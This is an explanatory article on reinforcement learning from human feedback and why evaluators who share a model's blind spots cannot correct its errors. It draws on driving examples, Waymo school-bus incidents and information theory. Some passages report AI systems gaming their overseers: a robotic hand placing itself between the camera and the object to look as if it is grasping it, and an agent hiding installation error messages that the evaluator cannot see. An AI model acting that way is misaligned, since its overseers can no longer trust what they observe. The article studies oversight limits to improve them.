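# Limits of human oversight when evaluators share a model's blind spots

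## How human feedback trains a model

Developers use human judgements to train and correct many AI systems. People label, score or compare a system's answers or actions, and the developers adjust the system to do more of what people judged to be good. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped shape language models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

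Human feedback is also a form of oversight, since developers rely on the people who give it to notice when a system goes wrong. But a person may overlook the same feature of a situation that the system fails to take into account. When the person and the system share a blind spot, even plentiful, consistent feedback can leave the error in place.

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing an action or answer in each situation. A chatbot's policy assigns probabilities to possible replies, given the conversation so far, and a robot's policy turns camera images and sensor readings into movements. The evaluator is the person, or sometimes another AI model, whose labels, scores or comparisons are used to train or check the policy. Because a policy in training produces far more answers than people could read, developers usually score them with a reward model, which learns from a limited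 amount of human feedback to predict the score the evaluator would give.

The idea of learning from human feedback is older than language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces it to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point in particular to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method in its present form.

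### From candidate answers to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence for a language model as beginning with imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to produce similar answers. This gives a starting policy that can at least follow instructions.

The starting policy then produces several answers to each new prompt, typically between four and nine, and human labellers rank them from best to worst. Developers break each ranking into pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six. Each pair is a preference comparison, a record that an evaluator preferred one answer to the other. Developers fit the reward model to these records.

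In the last stage the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. No human reads the answers at this point. The policy does not simply chase the highest score, however. Its objective is roughly

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy),

where the distance measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is a reliable guide only to answers resembling those that people compared. Without it, as Casper and colleagues report, language models often learn to put out nonsensical text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers can also go round the loop again, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers. Anthropic did so about once a week in an early study.

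Training from human feedback relies on comparisons rather than more human-written answers mostly because judging answers is easier than writing them. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the method, Lambert observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write the better one themselves.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer or run the code against its tests, and developers then use the result directly as the reward. They use human preferences where no such check is available, for instance in deciding which of two explanations is clearer.

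### Turning comparisons into numbers

A comparison gives an order, but the policy needs a number to maximise. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a reward, r. The probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

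If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73, so evaluators should choose A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. If r(A) rises to 3, the probability becomes 0.88. If the rewards are equal, it is 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

Fitting the reward model means working backwards from choices to rewards. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes the probability of that choice under the current rewards and takes minus its natural logarithm as the loss. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B gives a loss of 1.31. The procedure then adjusts the rewards to reduce the total loss. If evaluators keep choosing A 73 per cent of the time, the gap between the rewards settles near 1. If they split evenly, it settles at zero. The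 loss doesn't depend on whether an evaluator was right, so a vote has the same effect on the rewards whether it is mistaken or sound.

The formula is a fairly drastic simplification because it assumes that a single number can sum up an answer. Lambert lists some of what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the design of the annotation screen. He also notes that real preferences drift over time and change with the framing of the question. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula and learns from the same human choices.

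### What each form of feedback can convey

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback in practice, but there are others. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) sort feedback by purpose. A person may evaluate what the system did, instruct it on what to do, or describe something about the task. One of their running examples, a household robot that has to learn its owners' wishes, shows how these forms differ.

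A label is the form of feedback that takes the least effort. The owner marks a cleaning run as acceptable or unacceptable, or picks a category from a menu. The menu limits what the owner can convey. If the right category is missing, the owner has to choose another, and the learner can't detect the mismatch.

A score, such as three out of five, conveys more than a label or a comparison because it shows degree, but it is harder to give well. People are unsure how to put a number on success, they use the scale differently, and the order in which they see the examples affects their scores.

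Comparisons don't need a rating scale, but they don't record how strongly the evaluator prefers one option to the other. Casper and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose an evaluator always values type A actions at 1. The evaluator recognises the merit of type B actions 40 per cent of the time and values them at 10, but otherwise overlooks it and values them at 0. A then wins 60 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices ranks A above B. Scores would have put B first, with an average of 4 against 1 for A, but only because some of the evaluations registered B's merit. If every evaluation had missed it, B would have averaged 0 and ranked below A.

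To make a correction, the owner improves what the robot did, perhaps by moving a vase to a safer shelf. The developers can then train on both versions, treating the corrected one as preferred. A correction shows where the fault was, but it takes more effort than a score, and its quality depends on the skill of the person making it.

In a demonstration, the owner cleans the table while the robot watches. A demonstration can include behaviour that the policy would never have produced, whereas labels, scores and comparisons usually apply to behaviour it has already produced.

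A written critique can name the feature that matters, as in this example from Metz and colleagues: "These type of wooden surfaces should always be cleaned with a special cleaner." A score of two out of five for the same episode would not have shown the robot whether the problem was the cleaner, the cloth, the speed or the vase. Language carries a lot of information per judgement, but it is hard to turn into a reward because people write loosely and mean different things by the same words. Lambert says that developers do not often use critiques extensively.

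Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared these forms experimentally in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained separate reward models on ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description in ten simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, and then trained policies on each reward model. The descriptive forms generally did best, although demonstrations came first in a swimming task. However, a "description" was a value attached to a cluster of similar situations and actions rather than a written critique. The evaluator was also a program with access to the true reward and to expert policies. Some tests added random noise to its judgements, but it still had no systematic blind spots. The results are therefore much better evidence of how well each form conveys what an evaluator knows than of what happens when the evaluator's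 knowledge has gaps.

### Representations: which cases look alike

The information an evaluator can convey depends on which cases the evaluator can tell apart. Suppose a painkiller and a blood-pressure drug are both white tablets of the same size and shape, and can be told apart only by the tiny letters stamped on them. A pharmacist would see that they are different drugs, but a man without his reading glasses would think they were the same.

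A representation, in this sense, is the set of distinctions that an observer (a policy or an evaluator) makes. It sorts cases into groups, and the observer treats all the cases in a group the same way. If φ(x) is the group into which the observer puts case x, and the observer's response depends on x only through φ(x), then the response to x₁ and x₂ must be the same whenever φ(x₁) = φ(x₂). The man without his glasses cannot tell these two tablets apart, so no rule he follows for filling a pillbox, however careful, will separate them.

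Poor eyesight is the simplest reason someone might miss a distinction. They might also see the letters but not know what they stand for, or be too busy counting tablets to notice them. These groups can change. People learn, and training can lead a neural network to split one group into two if its inputs reflect the difference and something in the training favours making the distinction.

The evaluator and the policy may represent the same situation differently. For example, a robot may have a depth sensor while its evaluator watches a flat video, or a person may know that the neighbour's baby is asleep when the robot does not. People can sometimes report their own gaps. Metz and colleagues give the example of an owner who tells the robot that bad eyesight makes it hard for them to distinguish small objects. Developers can use this remark to decide which of the owner's judgments to discount,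 even though it does not evaluate the robot's behaviour. However, the owner can report the problem only if they know about it.

### Evaluator limits as researchers saw them in 2023

By 2023 researchers had identified many ways in which human feedback could fail. Casper and colleagues divided these into two groups, though they acknowledged that the distinction wasn't sharp. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF.

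The survey classed most of the evaluators' own failings as tractable. Companies could choose more representative evaluators, screen out people who hold harmful views or intend to sabotage the data, and reduce careless mistakes by improving working conditions. The survey also classed partial observability, where evaluators do not see everything relevant, as tractable. In its example, a robotic hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people gave feedback based on two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked the same to the evaluators as reaching for it.

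The survey classed the difficulty of the tasks as a fundamental problem. People judge hard cases badly even with full information and plenty of time. In one study the survey cites, evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Other fundamental problems in the survey include the possibility that a system learns to mislead its evaluators and the trade-off between rich feedback and feedback that is efficient to collect.

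The remedy proposed for partial observability was to give evaluators all the information in the policy's own observations. That would help only where those observations contain what the evaluator is missing. In two related passages, the survey noted that different annotators can make the same mistakes, and that developers often test a reward model by asking people whether they approve of the resulting policy, so the test tends to fail where the training failed. But none of the survey's entries dealt with an evaluator and a policy that lack the same information.

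When a person rating a model misses the same errors the model does, training on those ratings can reinforce the errors. For example, suppose a household robot fills a pillbox using a camera that detects the tablets' colour and shape but can't resolve the letters on them. The man who rates its work isn't wearing his glasses, so he can't read the letters either. The robot fills the pillbox wrongly every week, and he gives it five out of five each time.

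## What a representational blind spot is

The pillbox robot goes wrong because two different tablets look the same to its camera. Reinforcement learning researchers have an older name for this, perceptual aliasing, which means that several states of the world produce the same observation. It is often harmless. For example, a self-driving car that can't tell a fire engine from an ambulance will do fine if it pulls over for both. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) calls the harmful cases blind spots and defines them exactly.

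One example is a car trained in a simulator that has ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. When the car later meets an ambulance on a real road, it keeps driving instead of pulling over. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, a plain-language account of the research behind this example, compares the ambulance to a large white car, because the system does not distinguish between them. More practice in the simulator would not help, because no ambulance ever appears there.

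### The definition

Let s be a real state of the road and φ(s), as before, the group into which the policy puts it. Call such a group a perceived state, z, and the policy's action there π(z). Finally, let A(s, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is unacceptable. Then z is a blind spot if

A(s, π(z)) = 1 for at least one real state s with φ(s) = z.

Suppose z is "large white vehicle close by" and π(z) is to keep driving. That is acceptable if the vehicle is a van but not if it is an ambulance, so z is a blind spot. Retraining the policy to pull over at z would make the car stop for every white van. No action is right for both vehicles as long as they share a perceived state, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second model to predict which perceived states are blind spots, rather than trying to improve the policy. The car could then ask a person for help in those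 states.

The definition sets no minimum frequency, so one ambulance among a million vans is enough for a blind spot. Read literally, it also covers a policy that perceives everything relevant but chooses badly. The 2018 paper rules this out by assuming that the policy is optimal in the simulator, which leaves the missing feature as the source of error. Without that assumption, identifying a representational blind spot requires showing both that an action is unacceptable and that the error depends on a feature the policy lacks or ignores.

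### Why "acceptable" labels never prove a state safe

An evaluator who can see the real state labels the policy's action in that state, but the learning procedure can only attach the label to z. One correct "unacceptable" label is enough to show that z is a blind spot, but "acceptable" labels can't rule this out, however many there are, because they may all come from vans. If one in a thousand of these vehicles is an ambulance, a random sample of 500 will include no ambulances about 60 per cent of the time.

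A majority vote makes things worse because, as MIT CSAIL points out, it marks a perceived state as safe even if the policy acts acceptably there only nine times out of ten, and the tenth case may involve the ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard way of combining labels from unreliable crowd workers. It estimates how often blind spots are labelled "acceptable", and uses this to estimate how likely each perceived state is to be a blind spot given its labels. A classifier then extends the estimates to unlabelled perceived states. This step works only if blind spots tend to occur with something the policy does perceive, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

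### Corrections and demonstrations in two games

The researchers tested the method on two simple video games, each with a training version and a "real-world" version. In Catcher, a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. All the fruit was good in the training version, but in the real-world version some of the fruit on the right was bad, and the policy received a reward of −100 for being directly under it. The policy's input included the positions of the paddle and the fruit but not the type of fruit. In a variant of Flappy Bird, the hidden feature was the material of the pipes the bird flies between. The policy had learned to approach the pipes from high up, which was right for steel pipes but received −100 near low copper ones.

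The evaluator was a program that could see the hidden feature. To give corrections, it watched the policy play and stepped in whenever an action was unacceptable. To give demonstrations, it played the game itself, and the method treated every difference between the evaluator's move and the policy's intended move as a possible warning. These warnings are less reliable than corrections because two different moves can both be acceptable, so in a third condition the evaluator reviewed the differences afterwards and marked the harmless ones as acceptable.

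The results below are for a lenient evaluator, which objected only to the more serious mistakes. The F1-score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the blind spots and raises few false alarms.

| Feedback | Catcher: F1-score on states absent from the feedback | Flappy Bird: reward | Flappy Bird: how often the policy asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
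| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Corrections did better here because they covered the situations the policy would actually get into. A good Catcher player stays well away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations show almost nothing about what to do near one. In Flappy Bird, reviewing the demonstrations left the policy worse off than never asking for help. The review marked the early stages of the approach as safe, so the policy stopped asking for help there and flew on into states that no demonstration had covered. With a strict evaluator, which accepted only the best action, the three kinds of feedback scored about the same in Catcher.

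Corrections can also leave the most dangerous states unlabeled. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that the evaluator steered the policy away before it reached those states. In Catcher, the policy received somewhat less reward as a result than it did with plain demonstrations. The researchers got better results by also applying each "unacceptable" label to the states likely to come next, and by adding corrections to existing demonstrations.

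In Catcher, labels at randomly chosen states gave F1-scores of 0.70 or more and beat every realistic kind of feedback. So an evaluator that misses nothing where it looks can still leave blind spots undiscovered if it looks in the wrong places. The researchers left tests with real people for future work, so the experiments can't show how well human evaluators would do.

### When the evaluator has blind spots too

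*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the evaluator is perfect. In its driving example, the car has trained among cars and trucks but has never encountered an ambulance. The human recognises ambulances but usually drives on roads without large vehicles, and makes mistakes near trucks. The aim is to decide whether the car or the human should drive at any moment.

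Let F be all the features that the system can perceive. After training in the simulator, the policy relies on a subset of them, Fₐ. The human's actions depend on another subset, Fₕ, which the system has to infer from demonstrations. It does so in two steps:

1. It fits a statistical model that predicts the human's actions from the features in F, and keeps the features to which the model gives some weight. Ambulances make the cut because the human drives differently near them. The colour of the trees does not.
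2. It removes any feature that adds nothing to what the policy already uses. If a proximity sensor already gives the distance to the car in front, a camera-based car detector is redundant.

The remaining features are an estimate of what the policy is missing. When the human and the policy act differently in a demonstration and one of these features is present, the method records a likely blind spot of the policy. If none is present, it attributes the difference to human error. To find the human's blind spots, it returns to the simulator, assumes the policy is optimal there, and looks for states where the human's predicted action would be much worse than the policy's.

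Two classifiers learn from these records. For each new state, one gives the probability pₐ that the policy has a blind spot there, and the other gives the probability pₕ that the human has one. The policy acts if pₐ ≤ pₕ, and otherwise the human takes over.

This hand-off earned nearly as much reward as the best possible division of labour in both a new version of Catcher and a three-lane driving game, and far more than the policy or the human alone. It also held up better than either when the human made random mistakes. Choosing the right features was essential. Trees were green in the driving simulator and red in the real-world version, and when the researchers skipped the feature-selection steps, the method treated red trees as a sign of danger and always left the human in control. The "human" was again a program, which the researchers trained in a restricted version of each game, so they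 had built in the way its knowledge complemented the policy's.

All of this assumes that every feature needed to act safely (the set F*) belongs to Fₐ or Fₕ, so that the policy and the human together miss none of them. A shared blind spot is a needed feature that lies outside both sets. The paper excludes this case: "We do not handle the case where there are joint blind spots."

The method would be hard to extend to blind spots that the human shares. The demonstrations expose the policy's blind spots through differences in behaviour, so if the human also drives past the ambulance, there is no difference to record. The hand-off rule doesn't protect against this either, because it only compares the two probabilities and would put the human or the policy in charge even if both were 0.9.

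The table shows the four possibilities. Here, the policy "has" a feature if the feature affects its actions, and the evaluator "has" a feature if the feature affects its labels.

| | Policy has the feature | Policy lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator has the feature | A car braking ahead. Labels can correct the errors that remain. | An ambulance, for a car trained without them. The same perceived state attracts both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels, which expose the blind spot. |
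| Evaluator lacks the feature | A truck close by, for a person who doesn't know how to drive near trucks. Some good actions get bad labels, and training on them can make the policy worse. | An ambulance, when the evaluator's footage is too coarse to show its lights or markings. The labels are consistently "acceptable" and the error remains. |

### Absent features and ignored features

A policy can lack a feature in two ways. In the 2018 games, the policy's input did not include the type of fruit. The 2019 paper instead assumes that the system can perceive a great many features but has learned to ignore those that made no difference in the simulator. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the remedy is different. The policy needs a new sensor or another new input if the feature is absent, and training in which the feature matters if it is ignored.

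*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each kind of failure occurs in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one of its examples, a model calls a red traffic light green. The answer doesn't show whether the model failed to register the red or registered it but didn't use it. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, to look for the relevant evidence in the models' internal activity. They estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent after allowing for mistakes by the probes. Making the models attend more to the object in question corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. Both models are small and fairly old, and the questions covered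 only colour, material and shape, so the percentages may not carry over to driving. Still, when a model seems to lack information, it probably often has the information but doesn't use it.

Omissions in training data can cause this kind of gap. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models that fail to recognise a concept even though their vision and language components both represent it, because the concept was missing from the paired data used to connect the two. Similarly, a self-driving car with excellent cameras might fail to recognise an ambulance if the simulator it was trained in had none.

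People ignore information too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites research in which scientists could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. An evaluator may see the ambulance and still judge the driving as if it were not there.

A direct question is sometimes enough to tell whether a system has recognised something. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly placed a pale tussock moth on the East Coast of North America. The model answered yes when asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, so the error came after recognition. Because some models might answer yes to any name, the researchers also asked about three wrong names and counted the species as recognised only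 if the model rejected all three.

### Noise, values and weight

Evaluators and policies also make errors unrelated to blind spots. For example, an evaluator who sees the ambulance may press the wrong button. Such slips happen with both vans and ambulances, and collecting more labels and taking the majority will usually correct them. An evaluator with a blind spot gives the same wrong label whenever the missing feature matters, so asking again doesn't correct the error.

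Two evaluators may also see the same thing but judge it by different standards. The strict and lenient evaluators in the 2018 experiments had identical information about each state and the value of each action, but they disagreed about which states were blind spots because they used different thresholds for what was acceptable. With human evaluators, a simple way to check whether someone missed a feature or judged it differently is to point it out. Someone who approved of the car's driving because she had not noticed the ambulance will probably change her mind, while someone who saw it and thinks that slowing down is enough will not.

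A feature can also influence a policy, but too little. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The software was also designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way, and the car moved off. The bus influenced the cars, since they had stopped for it, but another consideration then outweighed it. Waymo changed the software's priorities.

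That may not have been the whole problem. In Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator says most of the incidents it is now examining came after the fix, and it has not yet determined their causes.

Ignoring a feature and giving it too little weight differ in degree. To tell which a policy is doing, developers can change the feature while holding everything else fixed and see whether the policy's action changes. If the action never changes, the policy has a blind spot. If it changes in some situations but not in all those where it should, the policy more likely gives the feature too little weight.

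### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident that is hard to classify. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

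The car and the human both got it wrong, but this was not a shared blind spot, because the software had a category for school buses with active signals. It was uncertain whether this bus belonged in that category, and its question was about exactly the feature that mattered. The car in the ambulance example, by contrast, lacks the relevant category and continues with full confidence.

The assistant's mistake is harder to classify. It may have been a slip, in which case a second assistant would probably have answered correctly. Or the images sent to Michigan may not have shown the lights or the stop arms clearly. The feature would then have been missing from the evaluator's view, and perhaps from the car's too if both depended on the same images. Investigators could find out by checking what was visible in the images and showing them to several other assistants. If most answered "Yes", the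 original reply was a slip. If nearly all answered "No", more human checks of the same kind would not have stopped the car.

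## The argument that labels cannot correct a gap the evaluator shares

Training labels can have the same limitation as repeated checks of the Austin images, and a short argument from information theory shows when it applies.

Let Z be everything the policy distinguishes about a scene, U the feature it misses (say, whether an ambulance is close by) and H the label the evaluator gives to the policy's action. The argument runs as follows:

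1. H depends on the scene only through what the evaluator distinguishes.
2. Among scenes with the same Z, what the evaluator distinguishes is statistically independent of U.
3. So among scenes with the same Z, H is independent of U as well. More labels will average out careless mistakes, but they won't reveal U.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sums up the first premise as "judgement is bounded by perception". This limit also applies to answers to questions such as "Are you missing anything?", so asking evaluators about their own blind spots doesn't solve the problem. Mahran notes one way around the limit, which is to show someone two look-alike scenes at once. Seeing them together is a new case, and the person may well spot the difference. Preference comparisons don't usually allow this, because they show two answers to one situation rather than two situations side by side.

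People also make random mistakes. The first premise allows for them, as long as they are no more common when an ambulance is present.

The second premise makes the gap shared, and it is a strong assumption. The evaluator may see many things that the policy doesn't, such as the colour of the trees, but none of them can be more or less common near ambulances once Z is fixed.

The conclusion then follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information to it. The label depends only on the evaluator's perception and chance, so if the perception contains no information about the ambulance, neither does the label. The same is true for a panel of evaluators if the second premise holds for their combined perceptions. Mahran shows that adding an observer improves a panel's ability to tell cases apart only if the new observer can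 distinguish two cases that no existing member can.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reaches a similar result for preference comparisons. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install a package normally or use a command that hides error messages, but a successful installation produces the same log either way. The comparisons therefore reveal only the average value the evaluator places on the two outcomes. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, a reward function that gives a very large reward for hiding errors fits the data as well as the true one does. This is not a shared gap, because the agent can tell the two outcomes apart, but it shows that the limit does not depend on the number of labels.

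### How much one label reveals

Conditional mutual information measures how much a label reveals about the missing feature to someone who already knows everything the policy distinguishes:

I(U; H | Z) = (uncertainty about U given Z) − (uncertainty about U given both Z and H)

Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A yes-or-no feature present with probability p has an uncertainty of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. In this notation, the argument's conclusion is that I(U; H | Z) = 0.

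Suppose 1,000 scenes look identical to a self-driving car, and 50 of them contain an ambulance. The car keeps driving in all of them. Before anyone labels a scene, the chance that it contains an ambulance is 5 per cent, which is 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The table shows what three evaluators would contribute, assuming they object whenever they notice an ambulance and never make careless mistakes.

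| Evaluator | Approvals | Objections | Information about the ambulance, per label | Car's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always notices the ambulance | 950 | 50 | 0.29 bits | 50 |
| Notices one ambulance in five | 990 | 10 | 0.045 bits | 50 |
| Never notices the ambulance | 1,000 | 0 | 0 bits | 50 |

Labels from the evaluator who always notices ambulances remove all uncertainty about whether a scene contains one. An objection from the evaluator who notices a fifth of them is also conclusive, but rare, and an approval lowers the chance of an ambulance only from 5 per cent to about 4. An approval from the evaluator who never notices leaves the chance at 5 per cent, because this evaluator would have given the same 1,000 approvals if half the scenes had contained an ambulance, or none.

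Labels can carry information even when they are all wrong. An evaluator who approved of driving past every ambulance and objected to driving past every van would be wrong 1,000 times out of 1,000, yet each label would still carry 0.29 bits, because a developer who spotted the pattern could reverse the labels. *L2CU* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a system combines a person's label with a model's prediction and, by learning the pattern of their mistakes, sometimes gets the right answer when both are wrong. However, the paper's short proof that this is possible assumes that the person and the model err independently, which they do not when they share a blind spot.

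### Information that the policy can't use

The car makes 50 errors whichever evaluator labels its driving, because it still can't tell the scenes apart. Pulling over every time would raise the total to 950. Pulling over at random in a fraction q of the scenes would produce 50 + 900q errors on average, which is lowest when the car never pulls over.

Correcting a blind spot therefore requires both that the labels carry information about the missing feature and that the policy be able to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a related distinction for encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain everything an eavesdropper wants to know, but it is useless to one who lacks the computing power to decrypt it.

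In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) separate the two conditions for expert forecasts. In their account, an expert adds information if the expert's judgement is still related to the outcome after controlling for all the information available to the algorithm, and they provide a statistical test for this. An expert can meet this condition while being less accurate than the algorithm. However, meeting it only makes a better combined forecast possible, and someone still has to work out how to use what the expert contributes.

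Good labels can help even if the car never learns to recognise an ambulance. Suppose that driving past one is 50 times as bad as stopping for no reason. Labels from the evaluator who always notices would show that an ambulance is present in 5 per cent of these scenes, so stopping every time would be the better policy. Labels from the evaluator who notices a fifth of them would make the rate look like 1 per cent, and driving on would seem better. With 1,000 approvals, there would be no apparent reason to stop. The car could also ask for help in these scenes, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed, but only if something had marked them as risky.

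### Conflicting labels as a warning

A gap that only the policy has produces conflicting labels, and developers can go back to the original footage to find out why they conflict. If the evaluator shares the gap, it produces no conflict for developers to investigate.

Developers can look for such conflicts without knowing which feature is missing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. They trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. In their dataset, some people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others had chosen the less harmful one. The answers explained 89% of the variation for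 the helpfulness choices and 77% for the harmlessness choices, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets without telling the reward model which was which.

This check is useful, although it doesn't identify the hidden context, and disagreement about values can trigger it as easily as a missing feature can. It would miss a gap that evaluators share with the model, because if they all approve, their labels have no variation to explain.

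The evaluator who notices one ambulance in five falls between these extremes, and the warning in their objections is easy to miss. An evaluator who never notices ambulances but presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time would also give about 990 approvals and 10 objections. People would naturally dismiss the objections as noise in both cases, and the same confusion occurs in robot learning.

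Relabelling would help to distinguish real detections from slips. If a second evaluator who also notices one ambulance in five looked at the 10 disputed scenes, they would object to about two of them. If the original objections were slips, the second evaluator would probably object to none. The way developers combine the labels also matters. With five such evaluators per scene, a majority vote would catch only about 3 of the 50 ambulances, whereas treating any objection as a warning would catch about 34. Treating any objection as a warning would also produce about 47 false alarms if each evaluator mistakenly objected to 1 per cent of the ordinary scenes.

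AI evaluators do seem to share some of the gaps of the models they judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared faults that a language model could repair by itself with faults that it could repair only with a user's feedback. A model acting as judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group, so it was worse at recognising the value of feedback when the model needed it. The overlap was partial, because the judge kept some of its accuracy on that group, and the result doesn't show how often human evaluators share a model's gaps.

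### Clues that stand in for the missing feature

Ambulances rarely appear without other clues. Other drivers pull over, for example, and an evaluator who never notices ambulances may notice that. This seriously challenges the second premise, since the evaluator's perception would no longer be independent of whether an ambulance is present.

The result depends on whether the policy has the clue too. Suppose that other cars are pulling over in 40 of the 50 scenes with an ambulance and in 10 of the 950 without one, and that the evaluator objects whenever the car fails to join them. If the car can't detect that the others are pulling over, the second premise is false, because each label carries about 0.17 bits of information about the ambulance even though the evaluator doesn't know it is there. The gap is then one-sided, and conflicting labels will be evidence of it.

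If the car can detect what other cars are doing, the 1,000 scenes do not all look the same to it, and it can learn from the labels to pull over when other cars do. Its errors then fall from 50 to 20 (10 unnecessary stops and 10 missed ambulances). So labels can reduce the harm from a shared blind spot by training the policy to better use the distinctions it can already make. But the 10 missed ambulances are in scenes that look like 940 ordinary ones to both the car and the evaluator, so the argument still fully applies to them.

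### Reactions to things people can't name

People may respond to a feature without being able to report it. In inattentional blindness experiments, people concentrating on one task fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025) tested more than 25,000 people and found that many of those who denied noticing anything had still taken in some information about the unexpected object. In one experiment, a red line appeared briefly while participants judged the lengths of a cross's arms. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6 per cent correctly guessed which side the line had been on, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Even people who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did somewhat better than chance as a group. Participants also tended to say "no" when unsure.

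Experts can also have faint impressions of this kind. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists and breast physicians mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate how abnormal each one looked from 0 to 100. Some of the scans had no visible signs of cancer but came from women who later developed it. A typical reader had about a 55.5 per cent chance of rating one of these scans higher than a normal one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Twenty of the 23 readers did better than guessing.

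Neither result contradicts the first premise, which covers anything that affects a judgement, whether or not the evaluator is aware of it. Alur and colleagues likewise count information that an expert uses "explicitly or implicitly". The experiments do show that an evaluator's statement that they didn't see the ambulance is weak evidence of a shared blind spot.

Still, the impression is useful only if it affects the label. The people in the inattentional blindness experiments all said "no" when asked whether they had noticed anything. They revealed what they had picked up only when the researchers told them about the line and made them choose a side, and those answers carried roughly 0.05 bits each, out of a possible 1. Similarly, a radiologist's rating of 30 instead of 25 records a slight suspicion that a choice between "normal" and "abnormal" would probably lose. Training labels tend to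 resemble the cruder questions, so much of this information may never get into the data.

### Representations that change during training

The argument so far has assumed that the car's representation stays fixed, but training can change which scenes a neural network distinguishes. Mahran accepts this and treats a model that has been trained further as a different agent with its own distinctions.

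This can help only with a feature that the input already reflects and the policy ignores. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that computing a feature from the input can make existing information more usable but doesn't create new information.

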